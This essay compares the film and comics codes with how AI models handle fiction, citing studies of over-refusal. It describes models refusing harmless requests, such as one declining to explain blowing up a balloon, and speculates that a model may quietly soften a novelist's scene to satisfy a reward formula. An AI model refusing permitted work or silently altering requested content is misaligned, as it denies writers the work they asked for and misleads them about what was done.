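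For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI changed what the training rewards, an approach it calls "safe completions". Raters now focus on whether the answer is safe and much less on whether the request looks suspicious. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and suggested alternatives. GPT-5 declined to supply the figures in response to the first pyrogen request and pointed to professional standards and manufacturers' data.

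OpenAI loosened its policy on crime at the same time. Under the older policy, the model refused anything that resembled advice on wrongdoing. The newer test is whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so a model may describe car thieves' well-known methods in broad terms but may not give a usable procedure. For a crime writer, this is close to the film code's rule on robberies, which let films show the crime but not teach the technique.

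Yuan and colleagues tested the change on about 9,000 anonymised ChatGPT requests, using two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer when the user's purpose was ambiguous and about as safe when it was plainly good or bad. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a flat refusal the lowest mark and any answer with safety advice or alternatives a higher one. More than half of the requests concerned wrongdoing, so the test provides little evidence about fiction.

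When a novelist's scene crosses a line, the new reward formula could lead the model to soften it without saying so, whereas the old training led it to refuse openly. The model now scores best with a version that passes the safety rater and still rates well for helpfulness, and the easiest such version may be a milder story. The helpfulness rater gives credit for explaining a refusal openly, which should help, but a competent scene with a gentler villain might score well with no explanation. This follows from the formula, but the researchers did not test it.

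### Why models refuse harmless requests

In its most famous literal-minded mistake, the CCA took a writer's surname for a reference to a monster. In an issue of DC's *House of Secrets* dated January 1970, the comic's host introduced a story as one he had heard from "a wandering wolfman". The code banned werewolves, and because comics were lettered all in capitals, the CCA couldn't see that the word was a name. It objected. DC explained that the writer was Marv Wolfman, and the reviewers relented on condition that the comic credited him by name. The story is an anecdote passed around among comics people and may have been embellished.

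Models make mistakes that look much the same. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows a model that explained why it would not say how to blow up a house, then also declined to say how to blow up a balloon and advised the user to "use caution when handling balloons".

Kim and Kim traced the refusal of harmless requests to the examples that developers use in safety tuning. A typical example answers a harmful request with a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by an explanation. They trained four small open-weight models on different versions of these examples and tested them on harmless requests with risky wording. When the examples had both parts, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B properly answered 39 per cent of the requests in one standard test. It answered 71 per cent when the examples had only the explanations, and 80 per cent when those explanations named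 the particular danger. All three versions complied with only 2 to 6 per cent of harmful requests.

Kim and Kim's explanation is that the same stock sentence opens hundreds of answers to requests full of words like "kill" and "steal", so the model can learn to connect those words with the sentence and rely less on the request's meaning. When they instead began every explanation with "Thank you for asking!", the model still answered only 44 per cent of the harmless requests, which suggests that a fixed opening can cause this problem even when it contains no refusal.

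In another experiment, the researchers attached the stock refusal only to training examples that contained one chosen word. With "shoot" as the word, the model answered 72 per cent of harmless questions about shooting, such as those about photography, down from 88 per cent. Its answers to questions about drugs, killing and stealing barely changed. The results for "money" are less clear, because those answers got worse whichever word the researchers chose.

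Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, approach the same problem through the mathematics of training. Take a harmful request, *x*, that developers train a model to refuse, and a different request, *x′*, that they do not train it on. To a first approximation,

change in the probability of refusing *x′* ∝ *K*(*x′*, *x*),

where *K* measures how similarly the two requests act on the model's internal numbers during training. If *K* is large, a lesson about one request spills over to the other. The researchers found that it stayed high throughout training between harmful requests and harmless ones that merely sounded harmful, such as "How to kill a python process", a programmer's question about stopping a piece of software.

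Lu and colleagues trained three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse more than 90 per cent of harmful requests, but they also refused more than 20 per cent of harmless requests that sounded alarming. Partway through training, the smallest model had about a one-in-ten chance of refusing an ordinary question.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the view that a company can't make a model more cautious without also making it refuse more harmless requests. The researchers identified eleven internal patterns linked to different kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions with missing information, and artificially strengthened them one at a time. Whichever pattern they strengthened, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose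 together. The choice of pattern mainly affected how the model refused.

That method made a crude change to finished models, and training offers more options. Kim and Kim sharply reduced false refusals by rewriting the training examples, with a small loss of safety on some tests. Lu and colleagues also reduced them, by training the model to separate the two kinds of request internally before teaching it to refuse. All three papers rely mainly on small models, so they are better evidence about the cause of false refusals than about how often current commercial models make them. Crime, war and horror stories are full of the words that trigger false refusals, so a model with this habit would probably refuse some requests for such stories wrongly.

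A model's mistake only partly resembles the CCA's. A reviewer in Murphy's office matched a word to a written ban, and one explanation corrected the mistake. Models have no rule against answering questions about balloons. A user can often get an answer by explaining, but the explanation normally doesn't change the model, so it is just as likely to refuse the next person who asks. Breen's office tended to make the opposite mistake of reading too much into things. When it reviewed *The Devil Is a Woman* in 1935, it took a view of a door in the rain as a sign of prostitution and had the studio cut the shot.

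### What the author could find out, and do

Breen ruled on films and Murphy on comics, and everyone in the business knew how to reach them. At OpenAI, dozens of employees have written parts of the Model Spec and people from many departments approve the final text, but none of them decides whether a particular story is acceptable. The trained model makes that decision in a few seconds, sometimes with a classifier.

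Breen gave his reasons at length, though a studio could not always tell a rule from a suggestion. Murphy's staff also suggested ways to bring a page within the code, but ComicsAlliance calls their demands "not terribly consistent". OpenAI now trains its models to explain refusals, which is an improvement on "I can't help with that". But a model writes its explanation the same way it writes any other text, and the explanation need not match the cause of the refusal. In the balloon refusal, the model cited safety guidelines, but Kim and Kim's analysis suggests that such a model is often reacting to a risky word.

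A studio could appeal Breen's rulings to the board of Hays's association, and it could always ask for a meeting. Murphy's rulings on comics were final on everything, in his office's phrase, "from a cover to a caption". Publishers could still argue, as DC did over Wolfman, or publish without the seal, as Marvel did for three issues of *Spider-Man* in 1971. A novelist can rephrase a request or try a different model. OpenAI also collects complaints about its rules, and according to Constantin it asked the public in October 2026 where they disagreed with the new edition. Those responses may improve a later model, but they don't help with the chapter the novelist is working on now.

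Under the two codes, the people responsible for a work knew what had changed. Columbia had Breen's letters, and a comics publisher had to have the panels redrawn, although a freelance artist may have found out later than the editor did. Audiences and readers saw none of this. Someone who asks a model for a story can tell when it refuses, but a softened story is harder to spot because the model writes and cuts at the same time, leaving no earlier draft to compare. The October 2026 Model Spec discourages this in principle, warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes.

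### Published works and private drafts

The systems differ most in what they control. Studios and distributors acted together and controlled access to audiences. Breen's staff also read unpublished scripts, but only those a studio meant to film, and their only binding power was over the finished print. A screenwriter could turn a rejected story into a novel. AI companies compete with one another, and each controls only its own writing tool. If a model refuses to write a scene, a novelist can write it unaided and publish it with any publisher that will take it.

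In that respect a model's refusal is much milder than the loss of a seal. But it affects more of the writer's work, because models respond to notes, abandoned versions and experiments that nobody else may ever read, and Breen and Murphy had no say over those.

Competition limits how far AI companies can restrict fiction, whereas the film studios took care to keep it from weakening their code. Joint control like the studios' was part of what the Justice Department attacked in 1938, and AI companies that agreed on common limits for fiction might face a similar complaint. Their models could still become similar without an agreement. Lu and colleagues, for instance, trained models from Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba on refusals written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. A developer who does the same may also adopt OpenAI's idea of what to refuse.

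## What the codes changed in films and comics

The reviewers removed some subjects, allowed others only if the story condemned them, and reduced others, above all sex, to hints that children were supposed to miss. Most of the evidence comes from individual works, because nobody seems to have adequately counted what films and comics contained before and after the codes took hold.

### Films before and after July 1934

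Popular histories usually describe a sudden change in July 1934, when Joseph Breen's office began granting the seal. BFI's *Pre-Code* says that no other act of self-regulation affected films so profoundly. Maltby accepts that films of the late 1930s differed from those of 1931, but he thinks they changed gradually. He also points out that the usual picture of the early 1930s as wild rests on about twenty-five films, roughly one per cent of the features Hollywood made between 1930 and 1934.

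Crime films fit his account. The studios agreed to stop making gangster films in September 1931, after an outcry over *Little Caesar* and its imitators. The historian Gregory Black (1991) notes in *Censorship* that the gangsters in those films already died at the end. Later films did more to discourage audiences from admiring gangsters. In *Angels with Dirty Faces* (1938), a priest persuades a condemned gangster to go to the electric chair screaming like a coward, so that the boys of his old neighbourhood will stop worshipping him. Crime remained popular. In September 1939 Breen put crime stories at 53 per cent of all films in production.

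The treatment of sex in films changed more. In September 1932 Jason Joy, who had run the script-review office since before the code, told Hays that 111 films were in production and that 24 of the most prominent dealt with illicit sex. In MGM's *Red-Headed Woman*, released that year, Jean Harlow plays a woman who rises in society through a series of affairs and ends the film living in luxury, unpunished. The studio treated this as comedy, which worried Joy more than a melodrama would have. Two years later, once films needed a seal, MGM drastically reworked Harlow's *100% Pure* as *The Girl from Missouri*, whose heroine wants a millionaire but insists on marrying him first.

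Films still had some independent women, such as Hildy Johnson in *His Girl Friday* (1940), who is the best reporter on her paper. But it became very hard to show a heroine who used sex to get ahead, enjoyed it and kept what she gained. That change also began before the seal. In 1933 Breen insisted that RKO's film of the Sinclair Lewis novel *Ann Vickers*, about a woman who flouts moral convention, draw "a clear distinction between right and wrong". RKO changed the plot so much that, in Maltby's judgement, the film contradicted itself.

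### Subjects that disappeared

Studios made some films without the subject that had prompted them. The director Fritz Lang wanted to make a powerful film against lynching, and MGM released the result as *Fury* in 1936. According to Black, Breen read the first script and told the studio that the film could not deal with racial prejudice, criticise Southern law officers or show a travesty of justice. The mob's target in the finished film is a white man.

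Other films never got made. MGM paid $200,000 for *It Can't Happen Here*, Lewis's novel about a fascist takeover of the United States, and dropped the film in 1936. Black blames Breen, who called the script "inflammatory" and demanded many changes. Maltby thinks it was a business decision. The studios depended on foreign sales, and foreign governments could shut them out. The two explanations overlap, since Breen's work included warning studios about foreign governments.

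Warner Bros. took a third course with *Madame Du Barry* (1934), a bedroom farce about the last mistress of Louis XV. Breen told the studio that the script was full of "vulgarity, obscenity and blatant adultery" and that he could not approve it. Hal Wallis, the head of production, answered that under such rules the studios might as well "go into the milk business", and started filming anyway. When Breen rejected the finished film, Jack Warner had to ask him to help save it. Breen removed the king and his mistress in bed, the references to mirrors above it, the transparent nightgowns and most of the other bedroom scenes. New York's censors still rejected the film until the studio added a written prologue presenting the story as a lesson in how a selfish king brought on a revolution.

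The *New York Times* called the film "blurred" and wondered why it never made clear what Du Barry was to the king. The film failed at the box office. Black admits that no version would have been a great film, but without the affair it had no story.

The comics code nearly eliminated whole genres. Before October 1954, nearly every publisher had at least one horror title and one crime title, according to a survey of the genres by CBLDF (2015), but afterwards both genres almost disappeared. So did comics about jungle heroines, which had relied on skimpy costumes. CBLDF also lists Westerns among the lost genres, but the company that became Marvel kept publishing *Kid Colt, Outlaw* through the 1950s and 1960s, so that can't be right as stated. Comics about talking animals and adaptations of literary classics were almost unaffected. CBLDF estimates that comics for older teenagers and adults disappeared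 for nearly fifteen years.

Publishers printed a few horror stories before the code and reprinted them in altered form under it, so the two versions can be compared directly. The lawyer and comics writer Joe Sergi tracked down such stories for CBLDF's *Tales from the Code* (2012). One of them, "Supreme Penalty", first appeared in a horror comic, *Black Cat Mystery*, and then in a space comic, *Race for the Moon*. It is about a world where criminals are punished by being shot into space in rockets. A scientist who opposes the practice murders a judge so that he will be sent into space and can prove that a man can return.

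In the original, prisoners die in the rockets, and the story ends with the scientist receiving a life sentence as an act of mercy. The reprint changes a prisoner's "I don't want to die" to "I don't want to go", and the judge turns out to be only wounded. The scientist is sentenced to life imprisonment in his own office. Since nobody was going to die, the sentence is no longer a reprieve, and the twist doesn't work.

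Some alterations were much smaller. In a 1948 story, the detective Mack Martin hits a gunman over the head with an office machine and asks, "Ever hear of a Dictaphone, stupid?" The gunman groans and his pistol goes off. When the story reappeared in *Penalty Comics* in January 1956, the publisher had whited out the machine, the groan and the gunshot but left the question, so Martin asked it while swinging his empty hands. Sergi takes the example from David Hajdu.

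Under the comics code, publishers reprinting romance stories sometimes removed characters' motives as well as covering up their bodies. Tom Brevoort (2021), in *Your Comics Code at Work*, compared a story reprinted in *True Brides' Experiences* with its original. In the original, Roxy deliberately looks for a rich man to take her places and buy her things. The reprint dropped every line that revealed this, leaving an empty caption and blank speech balloons, and turned a kiss into a peck on the cheek. Other reprints were changed less. In a 1952 story that Quality Comics reused in *Love Secrets*, Brevoort found few changes on the opening pages beyond some extra clothing.

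### Subjects kept with a moral attached

Warner Bros. learned to attach a moral to a film with *Baby Face* in 1933, a year before the seal. Barbara Stanwyck plays Lily, whose father has made her sleep with his customers and who then sleeps her way to the top of a New York bank. Before filming, James Wingate, Joy's successor as head of the script-review office, asked the producer, Darryl Zanuck, to show that Lily's kind of success "does not bring any lasting happiness", according to the film blog I See a Dark Theater. New York's censors rejected the finished film outright, according to the film channel TCM. On 19 May 1933, Warner sent them a letter listing what it had cut and reshot, which These Amazing Shadows' *Eliminations* (2011) reproduces from the state archives.

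The most important change to *Baby Face* was to a speech in which an old cobbler who reads Nietzsche originally advised Lily to exploit men. In the released version, he tells her to be "clean" as well as strong and defiant. The Senses of Cinema article "Baby Face" credits Breen with the new lines, which the studio dubbed over shots filmed from behind the cobbler's shoulder. The cobbler later sends Lily a letter scolding her for gaining power "the wrong way".

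The ending went through three versions. In the original script, Lily's husband, the bank's president, dies and she keeps his money. Warner filmed a gentler ending in which she has a change of heart, and then added a scene for the censors. In it, a bank director reads out a letter and reports that the couple "haven't a cent" and that the husband is a labourer in a Pittsburgh steel mill. *I See a Dark Theater* observes that Lily is back where she started, since the last shot is of a steel town like the one she had left.

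*The Bad Seed* (1956) is the best-known case of an ending changed to satisfy the code. Rhoda Penmark is a tidy, well-mannered little girl who murders people who get in her way. In Maxwell Anderson's play, adapted from William March's novel, her mother realises what she is, gives her poison and then fatally shoots herself, but Rhoda survives. Patty McCormack, who played Rhoda on stage and screen, said in MeTV's *The Hays Code prevented a much darker ending to The Bad Seed*, "So no one was left alive who knew what Rhoda really did."

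The director Billy Wilder wanted to film The Bad Seed first, but the PCA turned him away. According to TCM, the office cited a rule against films about crimes in which children take part. It also disliked the story's central idea, that Rhoda inherited her wickedness from a murderous grandmother, because this implied that she was not responsible for what she did. Warner Bros. then got approval by offering to punish her. In its film the mother survives, and Rhoda is killed by lightning when she goes out in a storm to fish a stolen medal from the lake. The director, Mervyn LeRoy, followed this with a curtain call in which the actress who plays the mother spanks Patty McCormack, who plays Rhoda. Warner advertised the film for adults only, and it took in $4.1 million.

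Wilder concluded that the office had favoured a big studio over an independent producer, and he may have been right. Still, the PCA accepted the film's talk of inherited evil, which had been one of its main objections, once the child died in the story. The lightning also leaves the play's question about blame unanswered, because Rhoda's mother finds out what she did, but Rhoda is punished by a lightning strike and never judged by a court.

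The screenwriter Ben Hecht, who co-wrote *The Front Page*, complained that any lawbreaker in a film had to "die, or go to jail, or become a monk", or else give back the money. Maltby writes that plots under Breen used "a calculus of retribution or coincidence" to punish the guilty or clear sympathetic characters.

Superhero comics needed little change to meet the code because the hero nearly always beat the criminal anyway. According to the fanzine Alter Ego (2011), superheroes had been losing readers since the end of the Second World War, while crime comics gained them. The crime comics were gone after 1954, and DC introduced a new version of the Flash in 1956. Marvel began *Fantastic Four* in 1961. CBLDF considers the superhero comics of the early code years much weaker than the older ones.

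Catwoman, a thief who flirted with Batman and usually got away, disappeared from comics in 1954 and returned in 1966, when she was popular on the *Batman* television series. Sergi suspects that she disappeared because she broke the comics code's rule that criminals must always be punished. That seems likely, but he cites no letter or ruling to prove it.

### Subjects left to hints

From the start, Joy had hoped films could use conventions "from which conclusions might be drawn by the sophisticated mind" while innocent viewers noticed nothing. Ruth Vasey calls this the principle of deniability, because a producer could always claim that the indecent meaning was the viewer's own idea. The historian Lea Jacobs notes that in *Camille* (1936) it is hard to say when or how Greta Garbo's character does anything wrong.

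*Dead End* (1937) shows how much a film could include under the code. It was adapted from Sidney Kingsley's play about the poor on a New York street overlooked by rich people's apartments. In the play, a gangster comes home to find that his old girlfriend has become a prostitute and has a venereal disease. Breen sent the producer, Samuel Goldwyn, seven pages of suggestions. He wanted no mention of the disease, no murdered policeman, less contrast between rich and poor, and less garbage. Goldwyn disliked dirt at least as much as Breen did, and had fresh fruit trucked in daily to litter the set.

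In the film the woman has a cough. An innocent viewer could assume she has tuberculosis, but the gangster's revulsion and some of the dialogue suggest the truth to anyone who knows about such things. Black was surprised at how much of the play's social criticism survived. The hero still has a college degree and no job, and a slum boy who faces reform school gets no easy rescue. Breen even lobbied for the film and recommended it to New York's censors as a plea for better housing.

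Comics artists learned similar tricks. In Charlton's *Hercules* in 1968, Sam Glanzman wanted to draw the queen of the Amazons torturing a girl over a fire, but the CCA did not allow pictures of women tied up. He instead drew the girl standing unbound on an iron ring hung from chains above the flames. According to *Alter Ego*, this looked a little silly because she could have jumped off at any moment.

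A hint works only if the viewer already knows about the thing being hinted at. Adults could infer an affair from a closed door, but no such hint could have conveyed the ideas about fascism in *It Can't Happen Here*. Under the code, hinting therefore let films deal with sex far better than with politics or race.

### How much of this the codes caused

Case studies can show that a reviewer changed a film, but not how typical the change was or whether films would have changed anyway. The available counts don't help much with either question.

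The largest early study was by Edgar Dale, a psychologist at Ohio State University. He used written plot summaries to sort 1,500 films by theme, 500 each from 1920, 1925 and 1930. Crime, sex or love was the subject of 82 per cent of the 1920 films, 88 per cent of the 1925 films and 72 per cent of the 1930 films, according to *Minds Made by the Movies*, a 1933 article on the research. He also had trained observers watch 115 films from about 1929 to 1931 with the script in hand and record clothes, gestures and settings. Of these films, 66 per cent showed drinking. Dale's method was good, but his films all came out before Breen took charge, and J. P. Mayer warned in *Sociology of film* (1946) that the figures therefore could not be applied to later films.

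Lary May's book *The Big Tomorrow* covers the later years. May sampled plots systematically from a trade paper, the *Motion Picture Herald*, and argued that films stayed hostile to big business through the 1930s and turned conservative only with the Second World War. If he is right, Breen's office removed less of the politics from films than Black believes. But May was counting what reporters wrote about films, and Screening the Past's *The Big Tomorrow* (2002), a favourable review, warns that a reporter's interpretation could affect the figures on matters such as the "progressive reform of society".

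A third study, *Quantitative analysis of the evolution of novelty in cinema through crowdsourced keywords* (2013), measured films' originality by how unusual their keywords were. It found a slight decline from 1929 to 1945 and a rise around the mid-1960s. The decline started five years before the seal, although the overall pattern resembles the code's rise and fall. The study attributes the decline to block booking, the studios' practice of making cinemas take films in batches, which guaranteed that unoriginal films would be shown. The study also combines every kind of novelty, so it can't isolate changes in crime, sex or endings.

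Other events also make 1934 hard to interpret. Sound reached more than half of American cinemas during 1929, bringing Broadway dialogue and plots to small towns. Then the Depression cut weekly admissions from about 100 million in 1930 to 60 million in 1933. Studios in urgent need of cash made provocative films for the big-city cinemas, where they earned most of their money. The industry's own ban on gangster films encouraged this. Joy wrote in December 1931 that with crime "practically denied them", the studios would almost inevitably turn to sex. The films of 1931 to 1933 were therefore unusually racy, and films were likely to become somewhat tamer once business recovered.

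Respectable films had also begun to make money. RKO's *Little Women*, released in November 1933, eight months before the seal, was a hit. The studios followed it with adaptations of Shakespeare, Dickens and Tolstoy, and sold the films to schools with study guides. Some of these were in preparation before the Catholic campaign peaked. *Production Trends* counts nearly thirty such prestige pictures among the sixty-seven films on *Variety*'s top-grossing lists for the decade. Mayer thought the change of tone reflected a wider shift in public opinion, and that the code was only a symptom of that shift.

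The censors' letters leave little doubt that the code changed particular scenes and endings, as when the bed was removed from *Madame Du Barry*. The general drift towards wholesomeness after 1934 had several causes, and the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

Television similarly makes it harder to isolate the code's effect on comics. Fewer than one in ten American households had a set in 1950, and almost nine in ten did by 1960. Television probably drew readers away from every kind of comic, perhaps older readers first. But it can't explain why horror and crime titles vanished within months while talking-animal comics, which competed with television cartoons, survived. The code is a good explanation for the loss of those genres, but a much weaker one for the fall in total sales.

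### Did the limits improve the work?

Some of the best-loved American films date from the code's strictest years, and many people have concluded that the limits helped. Maltby, who offers the best support for this view, calls the code an "enabling mechanism" as well as a repressive one, and quotes the view that it forced writers "not only to be cleaner but also to be cleverer". In *Bachelor Mother* (1939), Ginger Rogers plays a single woman whom everyone takes for the mother of an abandoned baby. She and David Niven never seem to notice how suggestive their situation is, so only the audience gets the joke. A reviewer praised the director for this, but Maltby credits the PCA.

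In a famous example from comics, the CCA objected in 1968 to the last panel of a nearly wordless page by Jim Steranko, in which the spy Nick Fury and a fellow agent embrace. The comic was due at the printer, so an editor, Roy Thomas, replaced the panel with a copy of a picture of a holstered gun from the top of the page. Steranko rang to congratulate him on the sexual symbolism, which Thomas said he had not consciously noticed. Thomas and many others think the change improved the page.

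Screwball comedy is weaker evidence for the code than it seems. Frank Capra's *It Happened One Night*, which set the pattern for the genre, came out in February 1934, before films needed a seal. Ernst Lubitsch's *Trouble in Paradise* (1932) has as much elegant innuendo as any later comedy, and its two thieves escape unpunished. Breen's office later refused to let Paramount reissue it. A defender of the code could point out that Joy's office was already at work in 1932, but that would support Joy's loose bargaining rather than Breen's stricter rules.

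*His Girl Friday* has a similar problem. Critics generally prefer it to the 1931 film of *The Front Page*. The earlier film was a political satire in which newspaper readers could recognise Chicago's mayor, "Big Bill" Thompson, and the remake was a romantic comedy with no particular setting. The director, Howard Hawks, made the main improvement without any censor asking for it, by turning the star reporter into a woman who was the editor's former wife.

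Film noir, the run of dark crime films that began in the 1940s, suited the code better than most genres because its characters were usually doomed anyway. The code can hardly have been the main cause of noir, since it had been in force for years before the genre appeared, and it delayed one of the genre's classics. In James M. Cain's novel *The Postman Always Rings Twice*, a woman and her lover murder her husband, and both end up dead. Even so, in 1934 Breen's office rejected MGM's plan to film the novel, and the studio did not release a version until 1946.

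The comics reprints are the closest thing to a controlled test, since the story is the same and only the rules differ. Sergi found a few that improved. In "Till Death Do Us Part", for example, the reviewers' cuts removed clumsy dialogue that repeated what the pictures showed. He judged that many other changes made no real difference, and that a lot of the rest made the story worse or nonsensical. Sergi is a critic of the code and writes for an organisation that campaigns against censorship, but the blank balloons and the missing Dictaphone don't depend on his taste. The test is still harsh on the code, because these were finished stories that somebody patched cheaply, and a writer who knew the rules from the beginning could have planned around them.

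The larger difficulty is that critics of the code can't point to most of the films it prevented. Its admirers can list masterpieces from 1934 to 1968, which show that talented people could do good work under the rules, but the list would look much the same if the rules had prevented twice as many films. Some of the losses are on record, such as *It Can't Happen Here* and *Killers on Parole*, a Universal script that Breen rejected in 1935 with "utter amazement". Most would have left no record, because writers don't submit scripts they expect to be refused. In August 1934, a month after the seal came in, Breen reported to Hays that the scripts reaching him had never been so overwhelmingly "of the right kind". Maltby attributes this to the studios having stopped submitting the others.

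## Who paid for the film and comics codes

American publishers released 3,161 comic books in 1952 and 1,512 in 1959. Sales were already falling before the Comics Code existed, though many histories blame the code for the collapse. Publishers were also losing readers to television and struggling to get their comics onto newsstands. The film code caused no comparable slump. Its harm is harder to count because it mostly consisted of parts actors never got to play and scripts producers rewrote or dropped.

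### How many comics disappeared

The most quoted figures are David Hajdu's. According to CBLDF, he found that the number of comics titles fell from 650 in 1954 to 250 in 1956, a loss of more than three-fifths. *'Operation Clean-Up' and After* gives a smaller drop of about one-fifth, from 364 titles in July 1954 to 293 in May 1956.

The number of issues published supports the smaller estimate of the loss, from 364 titles to 293. Publishers put out about 2,700 issues in 1954 and 2,054 in 1956, a fall of about a quarter. By that estimate, the average title had about seven issues in each year, which is plausible for a mixture of monthlies and bimonthlies. Hajdu's figures imply that the average rose from four issues a year to eight, and publishers are unlikely to have doubled their schedules in a slump. He may have counted every title that appeared at any time in 1954, including those that soon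 failed, but only the titles running at one point in 1956.

Sales figures are even less certain, though all the estimates show a steep fall. The trade paper *Printers' Ink* estimated that monthly sales fell from a high of 90 million copies in 1953 to 50 million in July 1955 and 40 million by the end of that year. Other estimates put the 1953 figure at 68 million. Plencner, in *Visualizing Comic Book Circulation Narratives*, explains that most such numbers come from publishers' unaudited statements and an advertising directory.

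### What the code did and what it didn't

Comics were already in trouble in 1953. Plencner cites the historian Jean-Paul Gabilliet, who puts the industry's peak in 1952, with total circulation of around a billion copies. Audited records suggest that Marvel helped cause that peak by flooding the newsstands. In the first half of 1952 it published seven titles both monthly and quarterly, so several issues of the same comic were on sale at once. The records don't include Dell, the largest publisher, so this isn't certain. In 1953 publishers put out only 9 per cent fewer issues, but they printed perhaps a third fewer copies. They were apparently adjusting to weaker demand, even though the baby boom was giving them more children to sell to. About a third of households had a television by 1952, and families with children were the most likely to buy one.

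Distribution was also breaking down. Wholesalers had been making newsagents take comics they didn't want. When the Senate hearings exposed the practice, the wholesalers stopped, and newsagents sent back whatever sold poorly. Some of the industry's earlier growth had therefore been artificial. In 1952, the government had brought an antitrust case against American News, a national magazine distributor. According to the fan history *Newsstand Period 1922–1955*, the company owned the country's largest newsstand chain, which refused to sell magazines that American News didn't distribute.

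The distributor American News collapsed in 1957, soon after Marvel had moved its comics there. Marvel then had to use a distributor tied to its rival DC, which limited Marvel to eight titles a month. These distribution problems, which were unrelated to the code, nearly put Marvel out of business.

The Kirby Museum's *The Real Reason for the Decline of Comics* tracks romance comics month by month. They fell from 70 titles at 23 publishers in June 1954 to 29 titles at 7 publishers in February 1957. The article notes that the decline began months before the first seals appeared on covers around March 1955, and argues that television spread too gradually to explain the sudden drop. It attributes the drop to Fredric Wertham's book, newsagents who began refusing comics, and the failure of the distributor Leading News.

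The code could have hurt publishers even before its seal appeared, because they began to obey it early. Charles Murphy refused to take charge of the review office unless they cancelled all their "horror and terror books", and they dropped thirty-five titles before the code took effect. But fifteen of the forty-two comics publishers had already closed in the summer of 1954, before the association that wrote the code was formed. The public campaign against comics may have caused those closures, but the code did not. New York's 1955 law on crime and horror comics probably frightened off other publishers, since nearly all of them had their offices there.

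The evidence supports little more than the comics scholar Amy Kiste Nyberg's conclusion that several companies folded partly because of the code, and that distribution problems and television also depressed the market.

Small publishers suffered most. Six of the eight largest publishers in 1954 were still producing comics in 1960, compared with only two of the next nine, which had each published between fifty and eighty issues a year. The code may not be the only cause, because small companies usually fail first in a slump, and the number of romance publishers fell by more than two-thirds even though the code allowed romance. The code was hardest on small companies that relied on horror and crime, because they had no funny-animal comics or teenage comedies to sell instead.

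### EC and "Judgment Day"

William Gaines's company, EC, was one of these. It published 263 of the 13,668 comic books that appeared between 1950 and 1954, less than 2 per cent, though admirers often write as if it had dominated the early 1950s. Its horror titles sold well for a company of its size, with print runs of about 400,000 copies an issue.

After the Senate hearings, Gaines himself called a meeting of publishers and proposed an association that would pay for research on delinquency and argue the industry's case. The nine publishers who came began by voting to ban the words "crime", "horror" and "terror" from titles, which would have got rid of his best sellers, so he walked out. When he cancelled his horror and crime comics that September, he estimated the loss at $250,000 a year. Wholesalers returned bundles of his comics unopened, and even after he joined the association and printed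 the seal, none of his replacement titles lasted more than a year.

His last fight with the review office was over "Judgment Day", a science fiction story that EC had first published in 1953. An astronaut named Tarlton visits a planet of robots to decide whether it may join a galactic republic. The orange robots make the blue ones live in separate housing and give them a lower place in society, so he turns the planet down. In the final panel, he takes off his helmet in his rocket, and readers learn that he is a Black man.

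In *Race, Shock, and Social Protest*, an interview with Chambliss, the literary scholar Qiana Whitted places "Judgment Day" among what Gaines called his "preachies", stories against racism and religious intolerance. Most of them tried to shame white readers by showing Black or Jewish characters suffering. In "Judgment Day", the mostly white readers instead identified with Tarlton, Earth's representative, for the whole story before learning that he was Black. Whitted adds that Black readers also enjoyed EC's comics and wrote in to support them.

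Gaines wanted to reprint the story in *Incredible Science Fiction* to replace one the office had rejected, but the office objected. Accounts differ on why. Popverse quotes Al Feldstein, who wrote the story, as recalling that Murphy told him, "It can't be a Black man". SF Encyclopedia reports that Murphy ordered a change to the last panel and backed down when Gaines threatened to tell the press.

Nyberg found three more versions. Gaines said in an interview that the office objected to the sweat on the astronaut's face, citing the rule against ridiculing any race, and backed down when he threatened to sue. In another version, Gaines never got approval and printed the story with the seal anyway. The Library of Congress' *Science Fiction Takes on Civil Rights* also describes the reprint as unauthorised. In the third version, EC's business manager said Murphy objected to the robots because his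 religion taught him that only human beings could think.

The first-hand accounts all come from people at EC, who had no reason to be kind to Murphy. They agree that his office tried to stop the story, but EC published it. The quarrel almost certainly took place in 1955. The issue, EC's last comic book, is dated January–February 1956, but publishers dated comics ahead, and Gaines had resigned from the association on 25 October 1955.

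If Gaines's version is right, the reviewers used a rule against racial ridicule to try to block a story attacking racism. A year earlier, an issue of *Lorna, the Jungle Girl* had carried the seal even though its cover, by Wertham's description, showed "colored howling savages" about to attack a white woman. One story and one cover can't establish how the office usually treated race, but they suggest that the clause gave Black people little protection.

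Gaines eventually made his fortune from his humour comic *Mad*, which the code did not cover because he had turned it into a magazine.

### Writers, artists and independent producers

Most comics artists and writers had nothing like *Mad* to fall back on. They were largely freelancers who worked for a fee and had no share in their work, so their income from a title stopped when it closed. CBLDF reports Hajdu's estimate that more than 800 creators lost their jobs, and adds that many of those who stayed lied about what they did for a living.

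Hajdu's book also lists the people who never worked in comics again after the purge. A Crisis of Innocence's *Comics Graveyard* gives the total as some 896 artists, writers, letterers, colourists and others. A list of names is better evidence than a round estimate because other people can check it, but it doesn't show why each person left. Some would have retired or moved into advertising anyway, and others worked for companies that were failing before the code. To estimate how many people the code drove away, we would need to know how many left the trade in an ordinary few years.

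Hollywood's screenwriters seem to have lost control of their work more often than they lost their pay. Many earned weekly salaries whether or not a scene survived. In Maltby's account, studios knew the rules so well by 1939 that leaving in a word like "lousy" was merely careless writing. A freelance writer with one unusual story to sell was worse off, because a studio that expected trouble with the code could buy something else.

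A big studio released dozens of films a year and could afford to lose a script, as MGM did when it wrote off what it had paid for *It Can't Happen Here*. Independent producers who wanted to test the rules risked far more, because they often had only one or two films in hand and needed the big studios' cinemas to show them. Script review did save small producers from shooting scenes that nobody could use, as long as they took the advice. Maltby notes that this saving had been the best argument Hays's staff had when they could only advise.

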